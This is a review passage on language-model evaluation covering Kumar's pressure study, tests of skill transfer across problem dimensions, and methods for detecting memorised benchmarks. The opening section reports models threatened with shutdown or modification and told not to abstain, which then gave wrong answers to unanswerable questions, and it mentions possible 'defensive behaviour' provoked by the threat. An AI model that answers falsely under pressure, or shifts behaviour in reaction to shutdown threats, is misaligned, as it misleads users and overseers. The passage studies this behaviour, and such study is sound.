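Kumar applied pressure in two ways, with a message threatening the model with shutdown, replacement or modification, and with an instruction that ruled out the cautious response. For multiple-choice questions, the instruction included "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." For ambiguous requests, it forbade asking for clarification, and for draft solutions, it stated that the solution was correct. The table gives overall accuracy for six of the models. Kumar ran the no-threat test separately,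 so it has its own baseline.

| Model | No pressure | Threat and forcing instruction | No pressure, second run | Forcing instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | 49.0% | 79.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 67.8% | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 66.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 83.4% | 84.5% | 82.4% |
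| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the 11 models lost 12 to 30 points when given both the threat and the forcing instruction. The threat alone made almost no difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro's losses on multiple-choice questions came entirely from the unanswerable ones, where its accuracy fell from 100% to 15.7%.

These measurements are good evidence that an instruction to answer can suppress abstention. Kumar points out that customer service bots and RAG products often have similar instructions, such as "always provide an answer". A developer who adds such an instruction may remove most of the caution the model showed when it was benchmarked without one.

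The measurements don't establish Kumar's explanation for the losses, "cognitive collapse", in which the training to follow instructions overrides a model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know. The instruction forbids the response that the scoring counts as correct, so a model that recognised an unanswerable question but picked a letter because the user insisted would get the same mark as a model that noticed nothing wrong. DeepSeek's steady accuracy on answerable questions fits models obeying the instruction at least as well as it fits collapse. Asking the models afterwards whether each question had an answer would help distinguish these explanations.

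Kumar also calls the forcing instruction necessary and sufficient for the collapse, which understates the role of the threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 9 points with the instruction alone and 30 with the threat added, so the two together did far more damage than either alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, adding the threat reduced the loss. Kumar suggests that the threat may have triggered defensive behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test this. The claim that the instruction alone harmed eight models also relies on a looser statistical threshold than the main test. Under the stricter threshold, the result holds for seven models but not for Gemma 3 27B.

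The two Claude models barely changed overall, which Kumar attributes to Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. General ability can't explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro started with almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the companies' models differ in many other ways, and no experiment varied only the training method. When told not to ask for clarification, however, Sonnet lost 20 points on the ambiguous requests and Haiku lost 14. These requests make up only 11% of the tasks, so the losses have little effect on the overall scores.

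## Testing whether a skill transfers across dimensions of a problem

Kumar's forcing instruction made models give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without it. Problem-solving skill can be just as fragile. A skill transfers when a model succeeds on problems that differ in a controlled way from those on which it learned or showed the skill. Such success is evidence against memorisation.

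A "dimension" of a problem can be spatial, as when a tester extends a rule from a line to a grid to a solid. More broadly, it is any property that a tester varies while keeping the others fixed, such as the problem's size, the skills it combines, the strategy it requires or the way it represents information. In the pen problem, a tester could add more classes of pupils, ask for the cost of the leftover pens as well, or draw the packs instead of describing them.

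Moving a rule to a higher dimension can also make it harder to infer. Reversing a row turns 1 2 3 into 3 2 1, but reversing a grid could mean a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip or a half turn. Not counting the identity, a line segment has one symmetry, a square has seven and a cube has 47. A model that has to work out the rule from examples therefore has more candidates to eliminate.

### A transfer ratio and its problems

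A simple way to express transfer is as a ratio:

Transfer ratio = accuracy on changed problems / accuracy on source problems

This ratio is an illustration, not an established standard, and four invented models show how it can mislead.

| Model | Source accuracy | Changed accuracy | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strong on the source problems | 90% | 63% | 0.70 |
| B: weak on the source problems | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |
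| C: guesses among four options | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| D: same procedure, longer problems | 86% | 54% | 0.63 |

Model B has a better ratio than Model A but gets almost every question wrong, and Model C has a perfect ratio because it has no skill to lose. Low source accuracy also makes the ratio unstable. If each set has 100 questions, three more lucky guesses on the changed set would raise Model B's ratio from 0.90 to 1.20.

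Model D carries out each step correctly 95% of the time. The source problems take three steps and the changed ones take twelve, so its accuracy falls from 0.95³ = 86% to 0.95¹² = 54%. It has the lowest ratio of the four, although it applies the same procedure equally well to both sets. A tester could detect that the drop comes from the number of steps by adding twelve-step problems in the source form, on which Model D would also score 54%.

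### One- and two-dimensional ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 50 easy ARC puzzles, all of which an older search program had solved. GPT-4 solved 13 of them.

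Xu and colleagues suspected that the input format was hurting GPT-4's performance on ARC puzzles. GPT-4 received each grid as text, row by row. The cells of a horizontal bar are next to each other in that text, but those of a vertical bar are a full row apart. They therefore created 1D-ARC, in which every grid is a single row. It has 900 tasks, 50 for each of 18 types of rule, according to *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025). GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 tasks that moved an object by one cell and 30 of 50 that removed stray cells. On three other types it solved only 11 to 14 of 50, about the same rate as on the ARC puzzles. One-dimensional tasks are also smaller and simpler, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

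Rotating the same puzzles is a better control because it changes neither the rule nor the number of cells. The table shows how many of 50 tasks GPT-4 solved, first with the grid as text and then with a list of the objects in it.

| Rule | Grid text, horizontal | Grid text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
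| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

A model that fills 46 horizontal shapes correctly has the concept of filling. Its failures on vertical shapes came from the format, and the object lists nearly eliminated them. On the 50 ARC puzzles, object lists raised GPT-4's score from 13 to 23. However, the search program wrote these lists and divided each puzzle into objects in the way that suited its own solution, so the lists may have supplied part of the answer.

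In newer results, one-dimensional puzzles can be harder than two-dimensional ones. *DiARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports scores for three small open models after fine-tuning on ARC-style puzzles. Before fine-tuning, none of the models solved more than 6% of either set below. ConceptARC contains two-dimensional puzzles grouped by concepts such as inside and outside.

| Model | ConceptARC (2D) | 1D-ARC | Transfer ratio, 2D to 1D |
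|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 58.1% | 51.7% | 0.89 |
| Minitron | 60.4% | 57.1% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5% | 42.8% | 0.44 |

Qwen3 was by far the best model on grids and the worst on single rows. A general ability to infer rules should have carried over to the simpler format. Qwen3 was fine-tuned on a large collection of synthetic puzzles, which may have limited its skill to two-dimensional layouts. Those puzzles may also have resembled the ones in ConceptARC, which would inflate its grid score and lower the ratio.

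### A2RBench: lines, grids and solids

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, added a third dimension and had language models write the puzzles. The process has five steps:

1. An author model reads sample ARC rules, then describes a new rule and its inverse.
2. A judge model rejects descriptions with obvious flaws.
3. The author model writes one program, f, that applies the rule and another, g, that undoes it.
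4. Software checks that g(f(x)) = x for every input x in the puzzle, and the judge removes trivial puzzles.
5. Another model writes up to nine further sets of inputs for the same rule, including edge cases such as empty grids.

This produced 72 rules and 703 problems, split almost evenly between sequences, grids and solids. Another 351 problems repeat some of these with different symbols. One grid rule swaps the top-right and bottom-left cells of every 2 × 2 block, so a block with rows 1 2 and 3 4 becomes one with rows 1 3 and 2 4.

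Ma and colleagues prove that a rule that passes the check in step 4 has a unique solution. The proof shows that different inputs give different outputs, but not that the examples in a puzzle identify the rule. The 2 × 2 example above also fits a rule that turns all the rows of a grid into columns, which is also reversible. The real puzzle includes larger grids that exclude this second rule, but in general only the judge model checks whether the examples are enough to identify the rule.

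Ma and colleagues report that models scored highest on one-dimensional puzzles, lower on three-dimensional ones and lowest on two-dimensional ones. They attribute the low two-dimensional scores mainly to puzzles written by one model, o4-mini, whose two-dimensional rules had more deeply nested conditions (conditions that apply only when another condition holds). The table gives the average nesting depth of each author model's rules and the accuracy of two of the models that tried to solve them.

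| Author model | Nesting depth, 2D | Nesting depth, 3D | GPT-5, 2D | GPT-5, 3D | Gemini 3 Pro, 2D | Gemini 3 Pro, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.33 | 1.40 | 23.3% | 36.9% | 22.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 1.00 | 4.25 | 36.7% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.33 | 35.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42.5% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.7% |

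Dimension and difficulty were therefore confounded. Without o4-mini's puzzles, GPT-5 scores about 38% in both two and three dimensions. Even with those puzzles included, not every model did better in three dimensions. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher in two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so by wider margins.

Ma and colleagues suggest that o4-mini had to simplify its logic to handle a third spatial dimension. GPT-5-Mini instead nested its conditions much more deeply in three dimensions, yet those puzzles were still easier for GPT-5 than the two-dimensional ones. Nesting depth is evidently only part of what makes a rule hard. Each average covers only about six rules, because the 72 rules are split across four authors and three dimensionalities.

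The human results differ between two breakdowns, so they don't show which puzzles were hardest. In one, people scored 72%, 64% and 69% on puzzles in one, two and three dimensions. In the other, five computer science PhD participants scored 94%, 88% and 23%. Overall accuracy is 68.5% in both, but they can't both be right if they describe the same people. If the second is correct, people found three dimensions by far the hardest, and Gemini 3 Pro outscored them there with 36%.

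A2RBench uses different rules for its 1D, 2D and 3D puzzles, so it does not directly measure whether a skill transfers between them. A direct test could apply one rule, such as a left-right flip, to the same 64 symbols arranged as a row, an 8 × 8 grid and a 4 × 4 × 4 cube.

### OMEGA: size, combination and strategy

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests transfer across dimensions in the wider sense. It uses mathematics problems generated from 40 templates and pairs training problems with test problems along three axes.

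| Axis | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory (larger problems) | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon form | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional (combined skills) | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative (a new strategy) | Count the five-letter words you can make from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words you can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each |

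The last pair illustrates a new strategy. In the training problem, 40 words have three c's, 60 have two and 30 have one, for a total of 130. Counting by cases like this takes longer in the test problem as n grows. It is quicker to start from the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times. For n = 5, that gives 243 − 3 = 240.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each type of transfer. Dziri (2025), a co-author, reports in a summary for the research institute Ai2 that accuracy on the exploratory axis rose by an average of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on harder ones. For logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% on familiar problems and reached 83% on harder ones. But for greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at the fifth level of difficulty stayed at 3% after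 training on the first four levels.

Accuracy on problems that combine skills usually improved by less than six points, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a failure to integrate skills that the model had learned separately. But for some pairs, the model had not learned both skills well. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 69% on rotated polygons but only from 6% to 16% on matching letter patterns. If a combined problem needs both skills, and success at one is independent of success at the other, even a model that combines them perfectly should solve only about 0.69 × 0.16 = 11% of such problems.

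On the transformative axis, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It improved by 10 points in one setting, but the model's working showed that it was still using the old method, on variants easy enough for that method to work. In a matrix-rank setting, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 70% to 40%. The model had apparently learned to apply the familiar method even where it didn't fit. These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model with a small amount of training, so they don't establish a limit for larger models.

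### Harder problems and abandoned answers

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. Accuracy started near 100% on the easiest problems and fell towards zero as complexity rose. Longer problems offer more chances for error, but a small, constant error rate per step can't explain the steepest falls. Dziri writes that two or three extra steps could reduce accuracy from 80% to near zero. At a constant error rate, a model that solves 80% of five-step problems would still solve 70% of eight-step ones.

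However, complexity levels may understate the extra work. A 12-sided polygon has 50% more sides than an octagon, but 54 diagonals compared with the octagon's 20.

To examine these failures, Sun and colleagues first confirmed that the problems fitted within the models' length limits. In one family of letter-counting problems, an efficient method needed to track only 36 states at the hardest level, yet no model found the answer in repeated attempts. For matrix problems, they had o4-mini label each line of DeepSeek-R1's working in responses with wrong answers. The share of actual calculation fell from about 65% at the lowest level to under 40% at the highest, while guesses about the answer became more common. The remaining calculations were more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have stopped doing the computation, not just made more mistakes in it.

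At the lowest complexity, about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Wrong responses were rare at that level. If the model was right 90% of the time, such cases would make up about 4% of all responses. The model also may not have fully solved all of these problems, because a correct number in its working can be a passing guess, particularly when few answers are possible, as with the rank of a small matrix.

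All four models date from early 2025, so the levels at which they failed are not current limits.

### Added constraints and restructured problems

*X-RAY* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, March 2026) changes problems by editing their formal structure. A language model translates a problem into code, and solver software computes the answer and checks that it is the only one. Editing the code then produces new problems with known answers.

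Some edits add a constraint. For example, a problem might ask how many positive numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 (there are 28), and the edit might also require the sum of the digits to be prime. Other edits change how the parts of a problem depend on one another. Suppose you have 20 stamps, each worth 1 or 5 cents, and want to be able to make every amount from 1 to 60 cents with as few 5-cent stamps as possible. Replacing a 1-cent stamp with a 5-cent one adds 4 cents to the total, so going from 20 to 60 cents takes 10 replacements. If you also allow 12-cent stamps, extend the range to 100 cents and ask for the fewest 12-cent stamps, you have to balance the numbers of all three kinds. The answer is three 12-cent stamps, with four 1-cent and thirteen 5-cent stamps.

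On the digit problems, o4-mini stayed accurate with one or two added constraints, while GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on how many numbers it had to search. On the stamp problems, both models solved a narrower range of cases as more quantities varied, and GPT-4o's performance declined faster. Gao and colleagues conclude that models handle added constraints better than a restructured solution space.

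The evidence for this contrast comes from two models and two families of problems that differ in more than the type of edit. An added constraint can also make a problem easier. If a number is divisible by 3, so is the sum of its digits, and the only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself. The constraint on digit sums therefore reduces the 28 numbers to just the number 3. A better comparison would apply both types of edit to the same problem and match the edited problems for difficulty.

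The overall results cover more models but don't separate the two types of edit. The table gives four of the eight models' accuracy on original and altered problems in GSM8K and high-school physics.

| Model | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: altered | Transfer ratio | Physics: original | Physics: altered | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 80.0% | 0.81 | 76.4% | 69.9% | 0.91 |
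| o4-mini | 98.7% | 80.5% | 0.82 | 79.6% | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 66.3% | 0.68 | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1% | 71.3% | 0.73 | 88.9% | 45.5% | 0.51 |

The models scored almost the same on the original GSM8K problems but differed by up to 14 points on the altered ones. In physics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of the four models on the original problems and nearly the lowest on the altered ones. Many of the altered problems are harder by design, so the drops in score don't measure how much the models had memorised. The differences between models are more informative, since every model faced the same kinds of change.

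### One rule in many versions

Another way to test transfer is to vary a single quantity within a rule. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations without relying on stored knowledge. Its benchmark, DRE-Bench, has 36 grid tasks at four levels: attributes such as size, spatial changes, sequences of steps, and physical concepts such as gravity. For each task, annotators wrote one program that generates inputs and another that solves them. The programs can vary, for example, how far an object moves, from 1 to 30 cells, or how many steps a plan has.

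OpenAI's o1 averaged 62%, 59%, 29% and 3% on the four levels, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58%, 63%, 36% and 1%. Most models failed at planning once a plan needed two steps. Difficulty does not always increase with level, though. DeepSeek-R1 scored 8% on shape tasks, which are in the first level, and 83% on rotation, which is in the second.

Changing only the direction of movement also had large effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct 95% of the time when objects moved down and 44% when they moved right. Yang, Chen and colleagues conclude that models handle vertical movement better than horizontal, but o1-mini did better when objects moved right (58%) than when they moved down (34%). DRE-Bench also treats low variation between versions of a task as a sign of intelligence. Like the transfer ratio, variation needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that fails every version also has no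 variation.

Newer models do much better on the original ARC puzzles than GPT-4 did. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports 88% accuracy for OpenAI's o3 at high effort, but questions whether such models use the abstractions the puzzles were meant to test. *PotARCin* (2026) addresses this question by having models use the same rule in five other tasks: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion.

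| Model | Original puzzle | Lowest of the five tasks | Highest of the five tasks | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 85.8% | 38.6% |

Some of Gemini's fall from 89.1% to 58.2% is expected, because getting five tasks right is harder than getting one right. If success on each task were independent, Gemini would get all five right only 40% of the time, so its successes cluster on the same puzzles. This could be because it grasped some rules fully and others not at all, or because some puzzles are easier than others. Kimi's transfer ratio from the original puzzles to its best task, inversion, is 1.35, probably because inversion is easier, not because Kimi's skill improved when the task changed.

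### Missing skill, longer computation or unfamiliar format

A failure on changed problems can have several causes, and each calls for a different control.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a skill | Test each required skill by itself | The model fails at least one |
| The model can't combine its skills | Predict the combined score from the separate scores | The actual score is well below the prediction |
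| The computation is longer | Lengthen the source problems equally, or allow more reasoning | The source problems show the same fall, or extra reasoning removes it |
| The format is unfamiliar | Put the changed problem into the source format | Accuracy recovers |

A missing skill is easiest to identify in a program whose operations can be inspected. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which isn't a language model, scored 83.1% on 1D-ARC but struggled with flips and mirror images because it had no operation for reflection. With a language model, testers have to infer the missing skill from its responses. Gao and colleagues read 100 wrong responses each from o4-mini and GPT-4o. Of o4-mini's errors, 34% were arithmetic mistakes in otherwise sound reasoning, 34% were breaks in the chain of reasoning, and 27% relied on invented conditions. Breaks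 in the chain made up 51% of GPT-4o's errors.

In one example by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5 gave inconsistent values for the forces in a collision between two ice pucks, while GPT-4o answered every step correctly when given the problem as a series of short questions. This suggests that the difficulty was in combining the steps, but a proper control would require giving both versions to the same model.

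The amount of reasoning can matter more than how new a model is. On a 108-problem subset of A2RBench, GPT-5 scored 38% using an average of 3,175 tokens per problem, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23% using 989. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reasoning budget. Rerunning GPT-5.4 with a larger budget would test this directly.

The formats of the input and the output can both affect a model's score. When Ma and colleagues replaced the symbols in their puzzles with unfamiliar ones but kept the rules, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 34.2% to 32.5%. Yang, Li and Wang cite results in which o4-mini scored 70.8% on ConceptARC when the grids were given as text and 8.1% when they were given as images. Ma and colleagues also report "collapse" rates of 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and 100% for Qwen3-8B, but that label covers both formatting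 failures and collapsed reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score of zero on A2RBench may therefore be poor evidence of whether it could infer the rules. Grading a model's stated rule separately from its output grid would help to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

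## Detecting memorised answers

A model that has memorised the pen problem will answer 15 whether or not it can do the arithmetic. Large structural changes to the problem might expose this, but they also make it harder, so a wrong answer could come from the added difficulty instead. Testers who suspect that a model remembers a test therefore make smaller changes, or look for traces of the test in the training data and the model's output. Memorisation can also distort confidence and error-finding scores, but researchers designed most of these methods to check accuracy scores.

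| Method | What the tester needs | Evidence of memorisation | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | The training data | Copies of test questions or answers | The model learned nothing from the copy |
| Truncate a question | A model that will continue raw text | The model reproduces the missing words | The ending was easy to predict |
| Write a new test | New questions of matched difficulty | Lower accuracy on the new test | The new test is harder |
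| Change numbers or wording | Altered versions of each question | Lower accuracy on the altered versions | Larger numbers or ambiguous wording |
| Change a condition | Altered versions that need a new method | The model gives the old method or the old answer | The new method is harder |
| Train on known items | The ability to train the model | The model solves trained items but fails near-copies | Ordinary errors |

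### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the test questions and the training text. A search for eight-word runs would find an exact copy of the pen problem but miss the same problem rewritten with a coach who buys 7 boxes of 12 balls. It might also flag an unrelated problem that ends with "How many does she have left in total?" Developers often delete training text that overlaps too much with a benchmark, as Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

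Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for copies of test questions, because most developers keep the data private. Llemma, a family of mathematics models, is an exception. Its developers published the data and found a very small number of GSM8K questions in it, but the models did almost as well on new questions of the same kind. Finding a copy of a question therefore shows that the data is contaminated, but not that the model memorised the answer.

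### Completing a truncated question

A tester without access to the training data can look for memorised wording by giving a model the beginning of a question and letting it write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which didn't include 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

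The table gives the percentage of questions whose text two models completed exactly after seeing the first 80% or 60% of it. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
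| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5, so their scores indicate the method's false-alarm rate. With 80% of the text shown, that rate is between 5% and 17%, probably because many questions end in stock phrases. With 60% shown, it is zero, so the 54.6% on MATH-500 is very strong evidence of memorised text. Minerva Math dates from 2022, yet Qwen completed almost none of it, so a test's age alone does not predict whether a model has memorised it.

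Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2% and 1%. This measure can wrongly suggest memorisation when a model reaches the right number by luck, as Llama did on one AIME 2025 problem.

A model that fails to complete a question from a fragment may still have memorised the answer. It may remember the answer but not the question's exact wording, or it may have learned from a paraphrase. A chat model may also reply to the fragment instead of continuing it.

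### Random rewards and reinforcement learning

The Qwen results cast doubt on some surprising claims about reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards correct final answers, but Shao and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. The training might draw out memorised answers, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. If the second were right, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen had never seen.

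To test for memorised answers, researchers generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with five steps and, separately, on 700 with ten. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

Random rewards could strengthen a memory because of how the training method limits changes in a token's probability. The method discourages any change of more than 20% in either direction. A token that starts at 0.5 can cross the limit at 0.4 or 0.6, so the corrections roughly balance. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so the corrections only push its probability up. If Qwen already gives the tokens of a memorised answer high probabilities, random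 rewards will tend to raise them further.

The untrained Qwen models scored much lower on MATH-500 when the questions were in a chat format, which they had not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from training therefore only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format.

The experiment does not fully isolate contamination, because the arithmetic expressions have no wording to interpret and the reward depended on how close an answer was, not just on whether it was right. Newly written competition problems would make a closer comparison. Even so, a gain by Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning unless the gain also appears on new problems and in other model families. The results do not count against reinforcement learning itself, since Qwen trained with correct rewards did better on the new arithmetic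 than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model.

### Comparing old and new tests

A new test needs only the model's answers, so it also works for closed models. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitates GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k, but so would any model if GSM1k were harder. They therefore matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, and ran three further checks:

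- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

The last check is especially useful because it uses two models that cannot have memorised the original, although both were too weak to solve many of the problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on the original. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no loss. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had evidently also learned some arithmetic reasoning.

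Zhang and colleagues then tested whether contamination explained the accuracy losses. They measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, assuming that it would be higher if the text was in the model's training data. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (the abstract labels the same figure r²). There were clear exceptions, such as the base and instruction-trained versions of Mixtral-8x22B, which had similar losses even though their probabilities for GSM8K were at opposite extremes. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without including it in the training data, for example by collecting similar training problems or releasing whichever version scores best.

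### Changing the numbers

Writing new problems is slow, but a template can generate thousands of variants. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers can be changed, then generated 50 variants of each. A template for the pen problem would have a teacher buy *a* packs of *b* pens and give *c* pens to each of *d* pupils, where *a* × *b* is at least *c* × *d*.

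| Model | Original 100 questions | 5,000 variants | Perturbation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 |

The perturbation gap is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain the gaps and hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

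Whether a gap is larger than chance depends on its standard error, which we can work out for Phi-3.5-mini. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n):

- Original questions: √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 3.2 points
- Variants: √(0.821 × 0.179 / 5,000) = 0.5 points
- Gap: √(3.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.3 points
- 95% confidence interval: 5.9 ± 1.96 × 3.3, or −0.6 to 12.4 points

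The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no loss as well as with a loss of 12 points. Generating more variants would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 original questions. The calculation treats every answer as independent, although each template has 50 variants. As a check, the scores across the 50 sets of variants have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, close to the 3.2 used here for one set of 100 questions.

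Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made this objection to the whole study in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better and 21 showed no significant difference. Two of the four significant results are doubtful, because the published table gives the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same variant scores as their respective instruction-trained versions, although their scores on the originals are quite different. When Ivanova and colleagues analysed groups of models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

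Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the gaps significant using a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. They reply that someone who understands a question should get every version of it right, so treating each answer as a matter of chance makes little sense. But they concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. Those assumptions seem more reasonable for a model that makes occasional arithmetic slips, though a non-significant result does not rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

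### Ruling out changed difficulty

A real gap could still come from harder arithmetic. In the example template from *GSM-Symbolic*, a child has 62 toys in the original question, but the variants allow only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that question's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers like those in the original and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. This 4.5-point difference involves no memory and is about three-quarters the size of the model's overall gap of 5.9 points, though it comes from only one template.

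Arithmetic errors seem to explain less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of its written calculations were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. At those rates, the chance of getting four calculations all right would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a May 2026 reanalysis by Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, retested 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty, so it compares each variant with the original question. Only eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this left four of the eight changes significant. For just two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation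 other than patterns learned from the training data. All the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the original study.

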